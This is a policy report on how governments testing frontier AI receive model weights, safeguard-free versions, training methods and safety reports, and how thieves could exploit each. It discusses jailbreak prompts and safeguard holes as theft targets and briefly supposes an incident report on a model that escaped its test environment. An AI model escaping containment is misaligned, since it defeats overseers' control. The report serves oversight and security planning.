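# Protecting frontier AI model weights and trade secrets held by government overseers

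## What an overseer might need to hold, and why it is worth stealing

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A government usually learns more about whether a model is dangerous when it has deeper access to the model and to how the developer built it. But deeper access also sends more of the developer's property, some of it dangerous in itself, through government offices and networks, where a foreign intelligence service can try to steal it.

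*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on auditing AI systems, argues that, resource costs aside, the stronger an auditor's access, the closer the auditor comes to being able to rebuild the system from scratch.

An overseer here means any public body that tests, inspects or regulates frontier AI, whether or not it can compel access. In the United States the main one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that tests frontier models, often before release. It was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), but it announced its current agreements with developers under the old name. The British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK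 AISI), is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report*.

These offices also work with models that are not available to the public. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed over 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, and developers frequently gave it versions with reduced or removed safeguards.

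### Weights, and versions without safeguards

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model or alter it. The policy research organisation RAND explains in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a frontier model's weights are the product of enormous amounts of computing, a large body of data and a long series of improvements in method. A developer would need all of these to reproduce the weights honestly. A thief needs only the model's architecture (the structure that training fills with numbers), which the weights themselves may reveal, and enough computing power to run the finished model. RAND's figures are old by now, but they show how much less it costs to run a stolen model than to train one. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while RAND put the cost of running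 a stolen model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

All this spending produces something that fits in a file. Claude's weights are stored in a single terabyte-sized file, and protecting it takes more of the Anthropic security chief's time than any other task, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. The file's size helps defenders somewhat, since a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice and block than the transfer of a short document. It helps less against someone with physical access to the machine, because a portable drive of that capacity fits in a pocket.

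Executive Order 14409 selects the models it covers by what they could do in a cyberattack, and a thief who takes such a model gets that same ability, ready to use. Nobody can recall the file afterwards. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) discusses models that a developer publishes too hastily, but much of its reasoning also applies to theft: copies can cross any border, the risk has no end date, and the authorities lose sight of who is using the model and for what. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly; the press reports it cites concern Meta and Mistral. A state that stole weights would presumably keep them to itself, so fewer people could misuse them, but the developer might never find out. Newer models will reduce the stolen model's commercial value,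 but not its ability to find flaws in software. Guarding a particular copy is pointless only where the developer has already published the weights, as the Chinese company Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 in 2026, according to NIST.

Most frontier models are trained to refuse dangerous requests and have separate filters, called classifiers, that screen inputs and outputs. Testers want versions without these safeguards, because when a model refuses, they learn about the safeguard but little about what the model could otherwise do. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, call a model without harmlessness training "helpful-only" and note that a malicious evaluator planning a cyberattack could ask it for help.

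The harm from a theft depends on whether the overseer has a password to the model or a copy of its weights. A stolen password gives the thief unrestricted use until the developer closes the account, after which the thief keeps only the answers already collected. A stolen copy of the helpful-only weights is permanent, like any stolen copy, and somewhat worse than a copy of the ordinary weights because the thief does not have to remove the refusals by further training (fine-tuning). This difference probably matters most for thieves with little expertise.

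### Data, code and know-how

The way a developer selects its training data is more valuable than the raw data. Much of the raw data, as RAND points out, comes from the public internet or from commercial sellers, so the developer never had sole control of it. An overseer trying to work out what a model may have learned about pathogens, for example, would want to know how much material on them got past the filters. At the fullest level of disclosure that Charnock and colleagues describe, the overseer would also see the proportions of each kind of data, the rules for excluding and de-duplicating text, and how the developer generates synthetic data. A rival who obtained all that could copy the method. The developer could not undo this, although the method would lose value as everyone's methods changed.

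Architecture and source code differ mainly in size. RAND considers an architecture harder to protect than the weights, because an engineer can memorise it and many more employees need to know it. A thief can't run an architecture by itself, but needs it to run stolen weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reports that the code for a complete training pipeline can reach tens of thousands of lines. Nobody could memorise that much, so a thief has to copy it, but the copy provides a working procedure for training new models, even if the developer later rewrites its own code.

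The same study is mostly about a less tangible asset, algorithmic insights, which are the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They arise in designing and training a model, in the cheap improvements developers make to a base model afterwards, and in running the finished product faster or getting better answers out of it. Their value can be measured by the computing power they save. For language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a laboratory two years behind on methods needs roughly eight times as much computing as the leader for the same result, and theft could close part of that gap at once.

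Stolen insights help a thief build several future models, while stolen weights let them use only one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had obtained the method before publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained from then on. However, a training method is useful only to an organisation with the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out. A group without them could at best sell it to someone else. So it seems that a state with a strong AI industry may want the insights more than the weights, and that a small group would want the weights.

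Insights are also the harder of the two to guard, because even an important one can be brief. The transformer is the design behind today's language models, and its attention mechanism is compact enough that participants in RAND's expert workshop thought an idea of that kind could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. A leaked insight can't be made secret again. Some insights give an advantage for weeks and others for years, until the field overtakes them or someone else makes the same discovery.

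### Reports on safety and security

An overseer that inspects the company as well as the model will also collect internal documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors to see training processes, governance records and how a company allocates its computing power, and to interview staff. The proposal is for private auditors, but a government inspector asking the same questions would need much the same material. The paper also accepts that many of these details are legitimately confidential.

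Internal safety reports record what the developer's own testers got a model to produce, and how. The full versions include transcripts of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues warn that these transcripts may contain information about specific pathogens or about holes in the safeguards. A developer that learns of the theft can close a hole by retraining a filter, but it can do nothing about hazardous biology that someone has already read. If it finds out in time, it can also repair the damage from the theft of prompts that defeat the safeguards, or of the exact thresholds at which filters activate.

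Descriptions of the developer's own security show which employees can reach the weights, how the network is laid out, and where monitoring is thin, so stealing them makes every other theft on this list easier. Of all the losses, this is probably the one a developer can best repair, by changing credentials and access rules, though rebuilding a network or replacing hardware takes longer. An overseer that supervises a whole industry may keep such descriptions for several companies in one place, which no single developer does.

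### How deep a tester can look

Testers describe the depth of their access with three terms from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, send them to the system and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals. White-box access is full access, including the weights, the activations (the numbers that pass through the network while it processes an input), the gradients (which show how changing each weight would change the result) and the ability to fine-tune the model. Access to documents, code and data about the model's development is a separate category, called "outside-the-box" access.

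A black-box test can be as simple as giving a helpful-only model a series of hacking exercises and counting how many it solves, but even this limited access produces material that could be used for distillation. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, describes distillation as capturing a model's outputs, working out how it reasons and training a different model on the results. In September 2026 the NSA, FBI and CISA warned that six China-based AI firms had run large-scale distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). An overseer's archive of test transcripts, with the model's unedited reasoning in it, would be good material for such a campaign.

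Grey-box access typically includes log-probabilities. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. A black-box tester sees only the chosen token, so a dangerous answer that appears once in ten thousand attempts will take about that many attempts to find. A grey-box tester who already has the answer in mind can feed it through the model once, read off the probability of each token and multiply them together to get the chance of that exact wording. But Charnock and colleagues note that a clever user can also use these probabilities to reconstruct parts of the model's design, such as the width of its internal layers.

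With white-box access, a tester can change a model's internals. One such test alters the activations partway through the network to see whether a model that normally refuses every dangerous request will then comply. Casper and colleagues argue that serious audits need this level of access, partly because black-box methods are unreliable at finding hidden flaws.

Researchers draw the boundaries between the levels differently. Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a white-box technique. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on the tester's own data as grey-box, and count it as white-box only when the tester can also redefine what the training rewards. An agreement to provide "grey-box access" therefore may or may not allow a tester to retrain the model.

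### Access without custody

These terms don't specify where the model is held. Custody means that the overseer holds its own copy of the weights. An overseer with access alone uses a model that stays with the developer, but can still examine it in great depth. Casper and colleagues coined the term "de facto white-box" for access that lets testers indirectly run any process they like on a model but not copy its parameters. They compare it with ordinary white-box access across fifteen auditing techniques, and copying the parameters is the only one on which the two differ. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) uses the same category. On this account, an overseer could in principle run every test without holding a copy of the weights that someone could steal.

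Giving an overseer access to a model without custody of its weights still carries some risk of exposing them. Activations and gradients help a determined user reverse-engineer a model, and Charnock and colleagues cite research in which such methods recovered internal parameters. They think a developer can reduce this risk by keeping the parameters on its own servers and giving testers access through an application programming interface (API), a controlled channel for sending instructions to the model, or by having testers work on its premises. The overseer is still in a better position than if it held the weights itself, because one successful intrusion would then yield the whole model.

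Kembery and colleagues proposed in 2024 that such choices deserved their own research field, "model access governance". They split each choice into three parts: which aspect of the model to share (weights, code, training data, outputs), in what style (sampling, inspecting, fine-tuning, modifying), and with which group. They found that existing research had concentrated on public release, neglected governments and their AI institutes, and often argued from theory because data on actual risks and benefits was scarce. They wanted evaluators to repeat their tests under different styles of access, companies to publish criteria for granting and withdrawing it, governments to consider regulation, and international bodies to work towards common rules. They also made a suggestion directly relevant to custody, that developers of evaluation tools should consider interfaces, such as fine-tuning through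 an API, that permit deep work but can later be switched off.

That solution suits weights, which are either on the overseer's machines or not, but it protects know-how much less. An inspector who reads a training recipe in a supervised room and takes no notes still remembers the gist. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who review several companies may unintentionally carry such knowledge from one to the next.

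## What governments receive today, and on what terms

Most of what governments receive comes through voluntary agreements, and few of the terms are public. Some laws let an authority demand material, but the most demanding measure is a bill that has not been enacted. Developers also supply models for governments to use in their own work, which has put at least one set of frontier weights on a government laboratory's computer. The table compares the main arrangements by the factors that determine how much a thief could get from each.

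| Arrangement | What the developer hands over | Where the model runs | Who may see it | Duty of protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements (voluntary) | Models before and after release, often with weaker or no safeguards | Undisclosed; classified environments possible | CAISI and evaluators from other agencies | Undisclosed |
| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Access to covered frontier models for up to 30 days | Undisclosed | Undisclosed; the NSA decides which models are covered | "Appropriate" requirements, details unpublished |
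| Senate bill S.2938 (proposed, compulsory) | Code, training data, weights and training details, on request | Open | Energy Department, possibly outside assessors | None in the bill |
| EU AI Act (compulsory) | Documents, information and access to the model | Open; the Act names APIs first | European Commission and experts it appoints | Confidentiality, cybersecurity, deletion after use |
| California's SB 53 (compulsory) | Incident reports and risk summaries | No model changes hands | State emergency office | Need-to-know limits on risk summaries |
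| Los Alamos (for use, not oversight) | Weights of an OpenAI model | The laboratory's supercomputer | Researchers at three laboratories | Unpublished |

### CAISI's agreements

CAISI's oldest agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from 2024. They gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. The agreements did not cover the other frontier developers and made no provision for telling the public about the tests.

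In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST says the agreements provide for testing before release, assessment afterwards and joint research.

NIST says that developers "provide" models with reduced or removed safeguards, which could mean sending the weights or giving evaluators an account on the developer's own servers. NIST's announcement doesn't specify where the models run, and no public document shows a developer giving CAISI a copy of its weights. Remote access seems more likely for ordinary tests, because an evaluator needs only an account to count how many hacking exercises a model can solve, and the developer keeps the only copy of the weights.

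Classified testing is harder to do remotely. Some test questions are secret because their wording would reveal something about a weapon or an intelligence method, so testers can't type them into a company's ordinary servers. The model then has to run on a system the government has approved for classified data, either in a government data centre or in a sealed-off part of a commercial cloud. A copy of the weights has to be on that system, even if the developer or the cloud company still controls it.

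It is unclear how often testing takes place in classified environments. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the tests will take place in such environments, but NIST says only that the agreements "support" such testing. That could be true even if no one has run a classified test yet. Some tests may also count as classified only because analysts study the results in a secure room.

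Evaluators from across government can join CAISI's tests, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies that CAISI convenes to work on AI and national security. If those evaluators work from their own offices, each additional agency brings more staff, and possibly another network, into contact with a model that will answer dangerous questions.

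The announcement mentions no government duty of confidentiality or security. Contracts of this kind normally contain one, so these very likely do too. A developer also has some bargaining power, because it can refuse to sign or offer access only through an account on its own servers.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump created another channel on 2 June 2026 by signing Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order addresses only the use of AI in cyberattacks. It instructs several agencies to develop a classified set of tests of models' cyber capabilities, and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting White House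 officials and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks.

The order also told the agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". Developers can help choose these partners, who get the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The agencies may share their assessments with developers, but the threshold for coverage is classified, so a company without access to it has to ask the government whether its model is covered.

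One clause attaches "appropriate" requirements to the government's access, covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, the developer's intellectual property, what officials may use the model for and what they may disclose. These are sensible topics to cover. Covering insider risk matters because network defenses do little to stop an employee who already has permission to use the network. Restricting use matters because some of the agencies involved would have their own uses for a model that is good at hacking.

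But the clause leaves the content of every requirement to the agencies that design the framework, some of which may also do the testing. It sets no security standard, makes no official responsible for a leak, and doesn't require anyone to delete material when the 30 days are over. It also applies only to access to covered models, so it doesn't protect a developer that shows the government an unfinished model to find out whether it is covered, or one whose model turns out to fall below the threshold. The framework may fill these gaps.

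A developer could not enforce the clause in court either, because the order creates no rights against the government. The developer would have to rely on a separate contract or on general law. Agencies must also carry out the order with existing funds, and the Congressional Research Service points out that this leaves it unclear how they will pay for some of the new work.

The order refers only to "access", which could mean an account or a copy of the weights. The Congressional Research Service expects participating companies to face more probing questions about architecture, training data and red-teaming results, so the government may receive know-how as well as a model. The Service also warns that gathering sensitive model details and data on cyber threats in federal systems could make those systems a target.

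### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by the order's 1 August deadline, which an official confirmed without giving details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 3 August). Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is not, but Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) that the White House had no plans to release it and intended to share the details only with companies that might take part.

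The US AI evaluation framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News, and on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). A Freedom of Information Act lawsuit has produced 132 pages of records, which reveal the framework "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The administration has since declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

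Any duty of protection is therefore in a document that participating developers can read but outside security experts can't. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a description of where a model is stored and who guards it would help a thief. But the government could disclose basic terms, such as whether it ever takes a copy of the weights and whether it must delete that copy, without telling an attacker much. Protect Democracy, the nonprofit that brought the lawsuit, made a similar distinction in its *Complaint* (2026). It asked for the framework's text, the participants and the terms of participation, but not the classified benchmarks and thresholds. Its web page on the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), says the review applies to models whose developers keep their code private.

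Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out reading its framework as a licensing requirement. Events in the same month probably made participation feel less voluntary. According to Protect Democracy, the Commerce Department's export-control office issued a directive to Anthropic on 12 June that led the company to suspend worldwide access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within ninety minutes. The office used a legal power never before applied to an AI model. Access to Mythos 5 returned first for a small group of "trusted partners", and the office lifted the controls on 30 June. This is a plaintiff's account, but the Congressional Research Service also reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend a model, and suggests that Congress consider how such steps affect companies' compliance. After seeing this, a developer may find it harder to refuse a request for deeper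 access, even if it doubts the government's security.

The order also set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House launched in July under the name GOLD EAGLE. Companies report vulnerabilities to it, and it helps decide which to fix first. They don't need to hand over a model, but a list of unrepaired flaws would still be very useful to a foreign intelligence service, at least until the flaws were fixed. Protect Democracy notes that the White House did not name the participating companies or disclose the terms on which they take part.

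### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September the administration added to these arrangements by publishing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026) that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general. The commitments cover internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

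Five days later the president announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The task force will consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). Its job is to put the Accord into practice, and Clayton may allow the industry to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*).

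By 16 October the Force had started a 120-day clock and told laboratories to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). That period should end in February 2027. Incident reports are a new kind of material for the government to protect. A useful report on a model that escaped its test environment has to explain which safeguard failed, and an attacker could use that explanation if the company has not yet fixed the problem.

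A self-regulatory organisation might collect audit reports from several competing developers, as a government overseer does. But as a private body it would not automatically fall under the security rules that bind federal agencies, so its founders would have to write those rules into its charter.

### Which government tests first

American officials have asked laboratories to let US agencies test new models before UK AISI does. The order similarly gives the US government its 30 days with a covered model before other trusted partners receive it. A foreign testing institute would presumably count as one of those partners. Protect Democracy describes the window as exclusive access before any other entity gets the model. Conner lists as an open question whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments at all.

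UK AISI tests models by agreement with the developers, as CAISI does, and has no legal power to insist on testing earlier in the sequence. Testing in sequence is slightly more secure because fewer offices have an open channel to an unreleased model at any one time, though it doesn't reduce the number of offices that eventually get a channel.

### Compulsory disclosure in the United States

Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies training the largest AI models to tell the US government the results of their red-team tests and how they protected their model weights. It did not require them to hand over the weights. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

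A bill now before the U.S. Senate would allow the government to demand model weights. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S.2938) on 29 September 2025. It would create an Energy Department programme to evaluate systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, supply whatever the programme needs. The bill says this may include the system's code, training data, weights, interface, and detailed information about its training and architecture.

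A developer that refused could not deploy the system and would face a fine of at least $1 million for each day of the violation. The bill sets no maximum. For the largest companies, the deployment ban would probably be the stronger threat, since a month of minimum fines comes to about $30 million.

The bill contains no duty of confidentiality or security towards developers. Its closest provisions are an opening statement that the United States needs a "secure testing and evaluation program" and requirements for classified testing. Classification would give the weights some protection, since classified material has its own handling rules, but the bill only requires the programme to offer classified testing. It doesn't require the department to classify the weights or store them on a classified system. The provision on "containment protocols" covers risks that tests reveal in the AI systems,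 not theft from the department.

The bill also doesn't settle whether the Energy Department must take its own copy of the weights or could examine them on the developer's machines. It allows independent third parties to carry out classified assessments but sets no conditions on how they handle what they see. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the bill makes no provision for what would then happen to the weights already collected. General trade secret laws would still apply, but they forbid or punish disclosure and don't specify how to store the weights securely.

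In its commentary *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, welcomes the idea that the government should receive essentially all information about a system before its release. MIRI proposes that the bill also require disclosure before training begins and before a company uses a system internally. That would help the government see dangerous capabilities sooner. It would also give the department training plans when a competitor could profit most from them, so the missing security duty would matter more.

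California and New York have passed narrower laws that require developers to submit reports but not models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The office must restrict those summaries to staff with a specific need to know and guard them against unauthorised access. The law exempts the reports from California's public records act. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers.

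### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has given the European Commission compulsory powers since August 2026. The Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over the technical documentation that the Act obliges it to keep, which covers matters such as architecture, training methods and data, along with any further information needed to check compliance. If that information is insufficient, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, can evaluate the model itself. It can also evaluate models to investigate systemic risks, the large-scale harms that the most capable models might cause, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations.

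To evaluate a model, the European Commission can demand access through APIs or other suitable technical means, including source code. The EU AI Act doesn't name weights in that list. The Commission could argue that other technical means include inspecting the weights, and perhaps taking a copy, but a provider could reply that deep API access is enough. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

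The Act's confidentiality article is much more specific than the protection clause in Executive Order 14409. It binds the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the law, including outside experts. They must protect trade secrets and source code, and request only data that is strictly necessary. They must also have adequate and effective cybersecurity measures, and delete data as soon as they no longer need it for its original purpose. The Commission may share confidential information with regulators in other countries only where an agreement guarantees adequate confidentiality.

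The deletion rule is probably the most valuable of these for a developer, because it limits how long the information can be stolen. The cybersecurity rule is weaker than it looks, because the Act doesn't specify whether "adequate" means the Commission must plan for ordinary criminals or for the best-equipped foreign intelligence services. Defending against those services would take a different kind of building and staff.

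### Models that governments run themselves

The case closest to government custody of a model was a deployment for scientific research, unrelated to oversight. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to deploy one of its o-series models, which reason step by step before answering, on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Scientists from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three laboratories responsible for US nuclear weapons, would share it.

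Running a model on Venado requires loading its weights onto the machine, so a government laboratory had frontier weights on its premises. OpenAI's announcement left open who controlled them. The laboratory's administrators could have had complete control of the weights, which would have given the laboratory full custody. Or OpenAI could have kept the decryption keys and the right to remove the model, with the laboratory providing only the hardware and the guards. In that case, the weights would have been in a government building, but the government could not have freely copied or altered them.

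Such deployments are becoming more common. In May 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A presidential memorandum of June 2026 tells the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, and to improve data centre security.

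These arrangements give a government experience in running valuable models on protected systems, and an overseer could draw on that experience. But they don't show that an overseer could safely hold the versions it would want. Staff at a weapons laboratory need help with their research and can leave most of a model's safeguards in place, while a tester often needs them removed. A testing office would also receive models from competing developers, many of them before release.

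## Why developers are reluctant to share

Most of these arrangements are voluntary, so developers largely decide what an overseer receives. Outside researchers have written most about theft and leaks, while executives' best-known complaints are about delay and duplication.

### Theft and leaks

Every extra copy of a model's weights gives attackers another building, network and group of employees to target. This objection to sharing is strongest when an overseer wants its own copy, and much weaker when its testers use the model on the developer's servers. It also applies to recipients other than governments, so a developer that already keeps weights in commercial data centres or supplies them to defence contractors has to argue that the overseer would guard them less well. Past breaches at government agencies make that argument hard to dismiss. However, Charnock and colleagues consider leaks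 by outside evaluators unlikely and think developers can probably manage the risk with safeguards that other industries already use.

Inspectors might also take what they learn to a competitor. This risk applies to training details but not to weights, since nobody can memorise a terabyte of numbers. Charnock and colleagues list precautions such as accounts that expire automatically, escorted visits, document rooms and dividing duties between inspectors. Dividing duties probably reduces this risk the most, because an inspector who has seen how a company selects its data, but not its training code, can't give a rival the whole method.

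Inspectors also change jobs. UK AISI recruited from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories, according to the think tank CEPA, which also quotes a researcher who helped create the institute and later set out to start an AI company. Such moves are normal and don't imply that anyone took secrets. Developers' own employees, who far outnumber inspectors, also leave for competitors, but they usually know only one company's current methods, while an inspector may know those of several.

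Disclosure can also weaken a developer's legal position, because the law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. This matters most for training methods, because a court could order a rival company to stop using them. The threat of a lawsuit is unlikely to deter a foreign intelligence service from stealing weights. The concern is therefore mainly commercial, and it applies to disclosure to anyone, including a business partner. A confidentiality agreement largely addresses it.

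### Information that a government can use against the developer

In February 2024 Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta were pressing the British institute to explain how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found risks, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Verge Today's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*. At the time no British policy prevented a company from releasing a model that had failed a test, and the companies evidently wanted to know whether that would change.

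RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, reports that laboratories are reluctant to give the European Union's AI Office access because it is a regulator. A regulator needs to be able to act on what it learns, so this is partly an objection to regulation itself. The objection is more reasonable when it concerns unrelated uses of the information, such as an agency quoting a safety report in a contract dispute.

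Test results and incident reports are the most obvious evidence for enforcement, but an overseer can also get evidence from the weights. With its own copy, it can keep testing the model for years on questions the developer never agreed to.

Sharing only with an office that has no power to punish doesn't fully remove developers' reluctance. CAISI has no such power, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026. RUSI attributes the directive partly to a disagreement over a suspected jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. No public evidence connects the directive to a CAISI test, but a developer deciding whether to tell CAISI about a newly discovered jailbreak would probably think of the directive.

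### Several governments, and the cost in staff time

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico in 2024 that AI companies could not be expected to jump through hoops in every jurisdiction. He called the American institute Meta's principal partner. If governments want to hold copies themselves, this is also a security argument, because it is easier to steal a copy when five governments have one than when only one does. If they only want documents or remote access, the problem is mostly duplicated work, which a common standard would reduce. RUSI notes that no such standard exists, so each laboratory has to negotiate separately with each government. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access without defining it.

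A single test takes up staff time. Charnock and colleagues point out that experienced people have to set up the safeguards for outside access, and that longer evaluations need employees to oversee them and may delay a release. Developers keep the tests short. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated liaison and standard protocols, which would save some time. But the burden would exist under any regulator, and it grows with the depth of the test.

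Reducing the work that testing creates for a developer's engineers can increase the risk of theft. If an overseer takes a copy of the weights and runs its own tests, the engineers have less to do, but there is another copy to steal. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the engineers have to build and supervise the overseer's access. A company that objects both to handing over a copy and to the work of supporting remote tests is in effect asking for less testing.

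### Secrecy as protection from scrutiny

Secrecy also protects a developer from criticism. A company that decides which test results to publish can leave out the bad ones, and outsiders may not know whether it tested the released model or a differently trained variant. Charnock and colleagues argue that stable outside access makes selective reporting harder. They add that outside testers can find blind spots and badly chosen danger thresholds that the company's staff missed. Deeper access can also help the developer, because a tester with more time and context is less likely to report a danger that isn't there.

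A developer that refuses to share its training recipe may fear theft, since the recipe is valuable to foreign states and commercial rivals, or it may fear scrutiny. It is hard to tell which from the refusal alone, but the developer's response to better security would be stronger evidence. A developer worried about theft should become more willing to show the recipe once inspectors agree to read it on the company's premises and take nothing away. A developer that still refuses is probably worried about scrutiny or about what the inspectors will remember.

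What a developer gives customers and contractors can also help show whether security is its reason for refusing overseers. A company that lets a contractor hold a model under weak security terms, but refuses an overseer offering stronger ones, has some other motive. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison because few agreements are public. The content of the withheld material matters too, since a one-page summary of failed tests, with the prompts removed, would give an attacker very little but could badly embarrass the company.

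### Britain's early access, promised and delivered

In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the British government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) reported that it was unclear what they had agreed to share. At the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit that November, Sunak announced that governments and companies had agreed to test new models before release. A new institute would do the testing. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) reported that it was unclear whether the agreement was binding.

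In 2024 Politico reported, citing four people close to the matter, that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models and had not given the institute access for pre-release testing. Anthropic had released its latest models in March, also without this testing. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company was working with the institute on how testing might work, and called such testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

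Other evidence suggests that the difficulty could be overcome. AISI's own account of that period says it tested one frontier model before deployment. Google's Gemini Ultra was among the models AISI tested before launch, according to three people cited in a Time magazine article, extracted on DiscountMags. Clark's and Clegg's remarks are about practical difficulty and duplication, not theft. Theft of the weights could hardly have been Meta's main worry, because the company was publishing its Llama models' weights for anyone to download. It is also hard to say that any company broke its word, because the announcements did not make clear what each company was promising.

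Access then improved, although Parliament gave the institute no power to demand it. By November 2024 it had tested 16 models, according to *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024). They included OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both before release. CEPA later reported that the institute had agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for testing before deployment. Access also deepened. AISI says that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. In May 2026 AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft that covers dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

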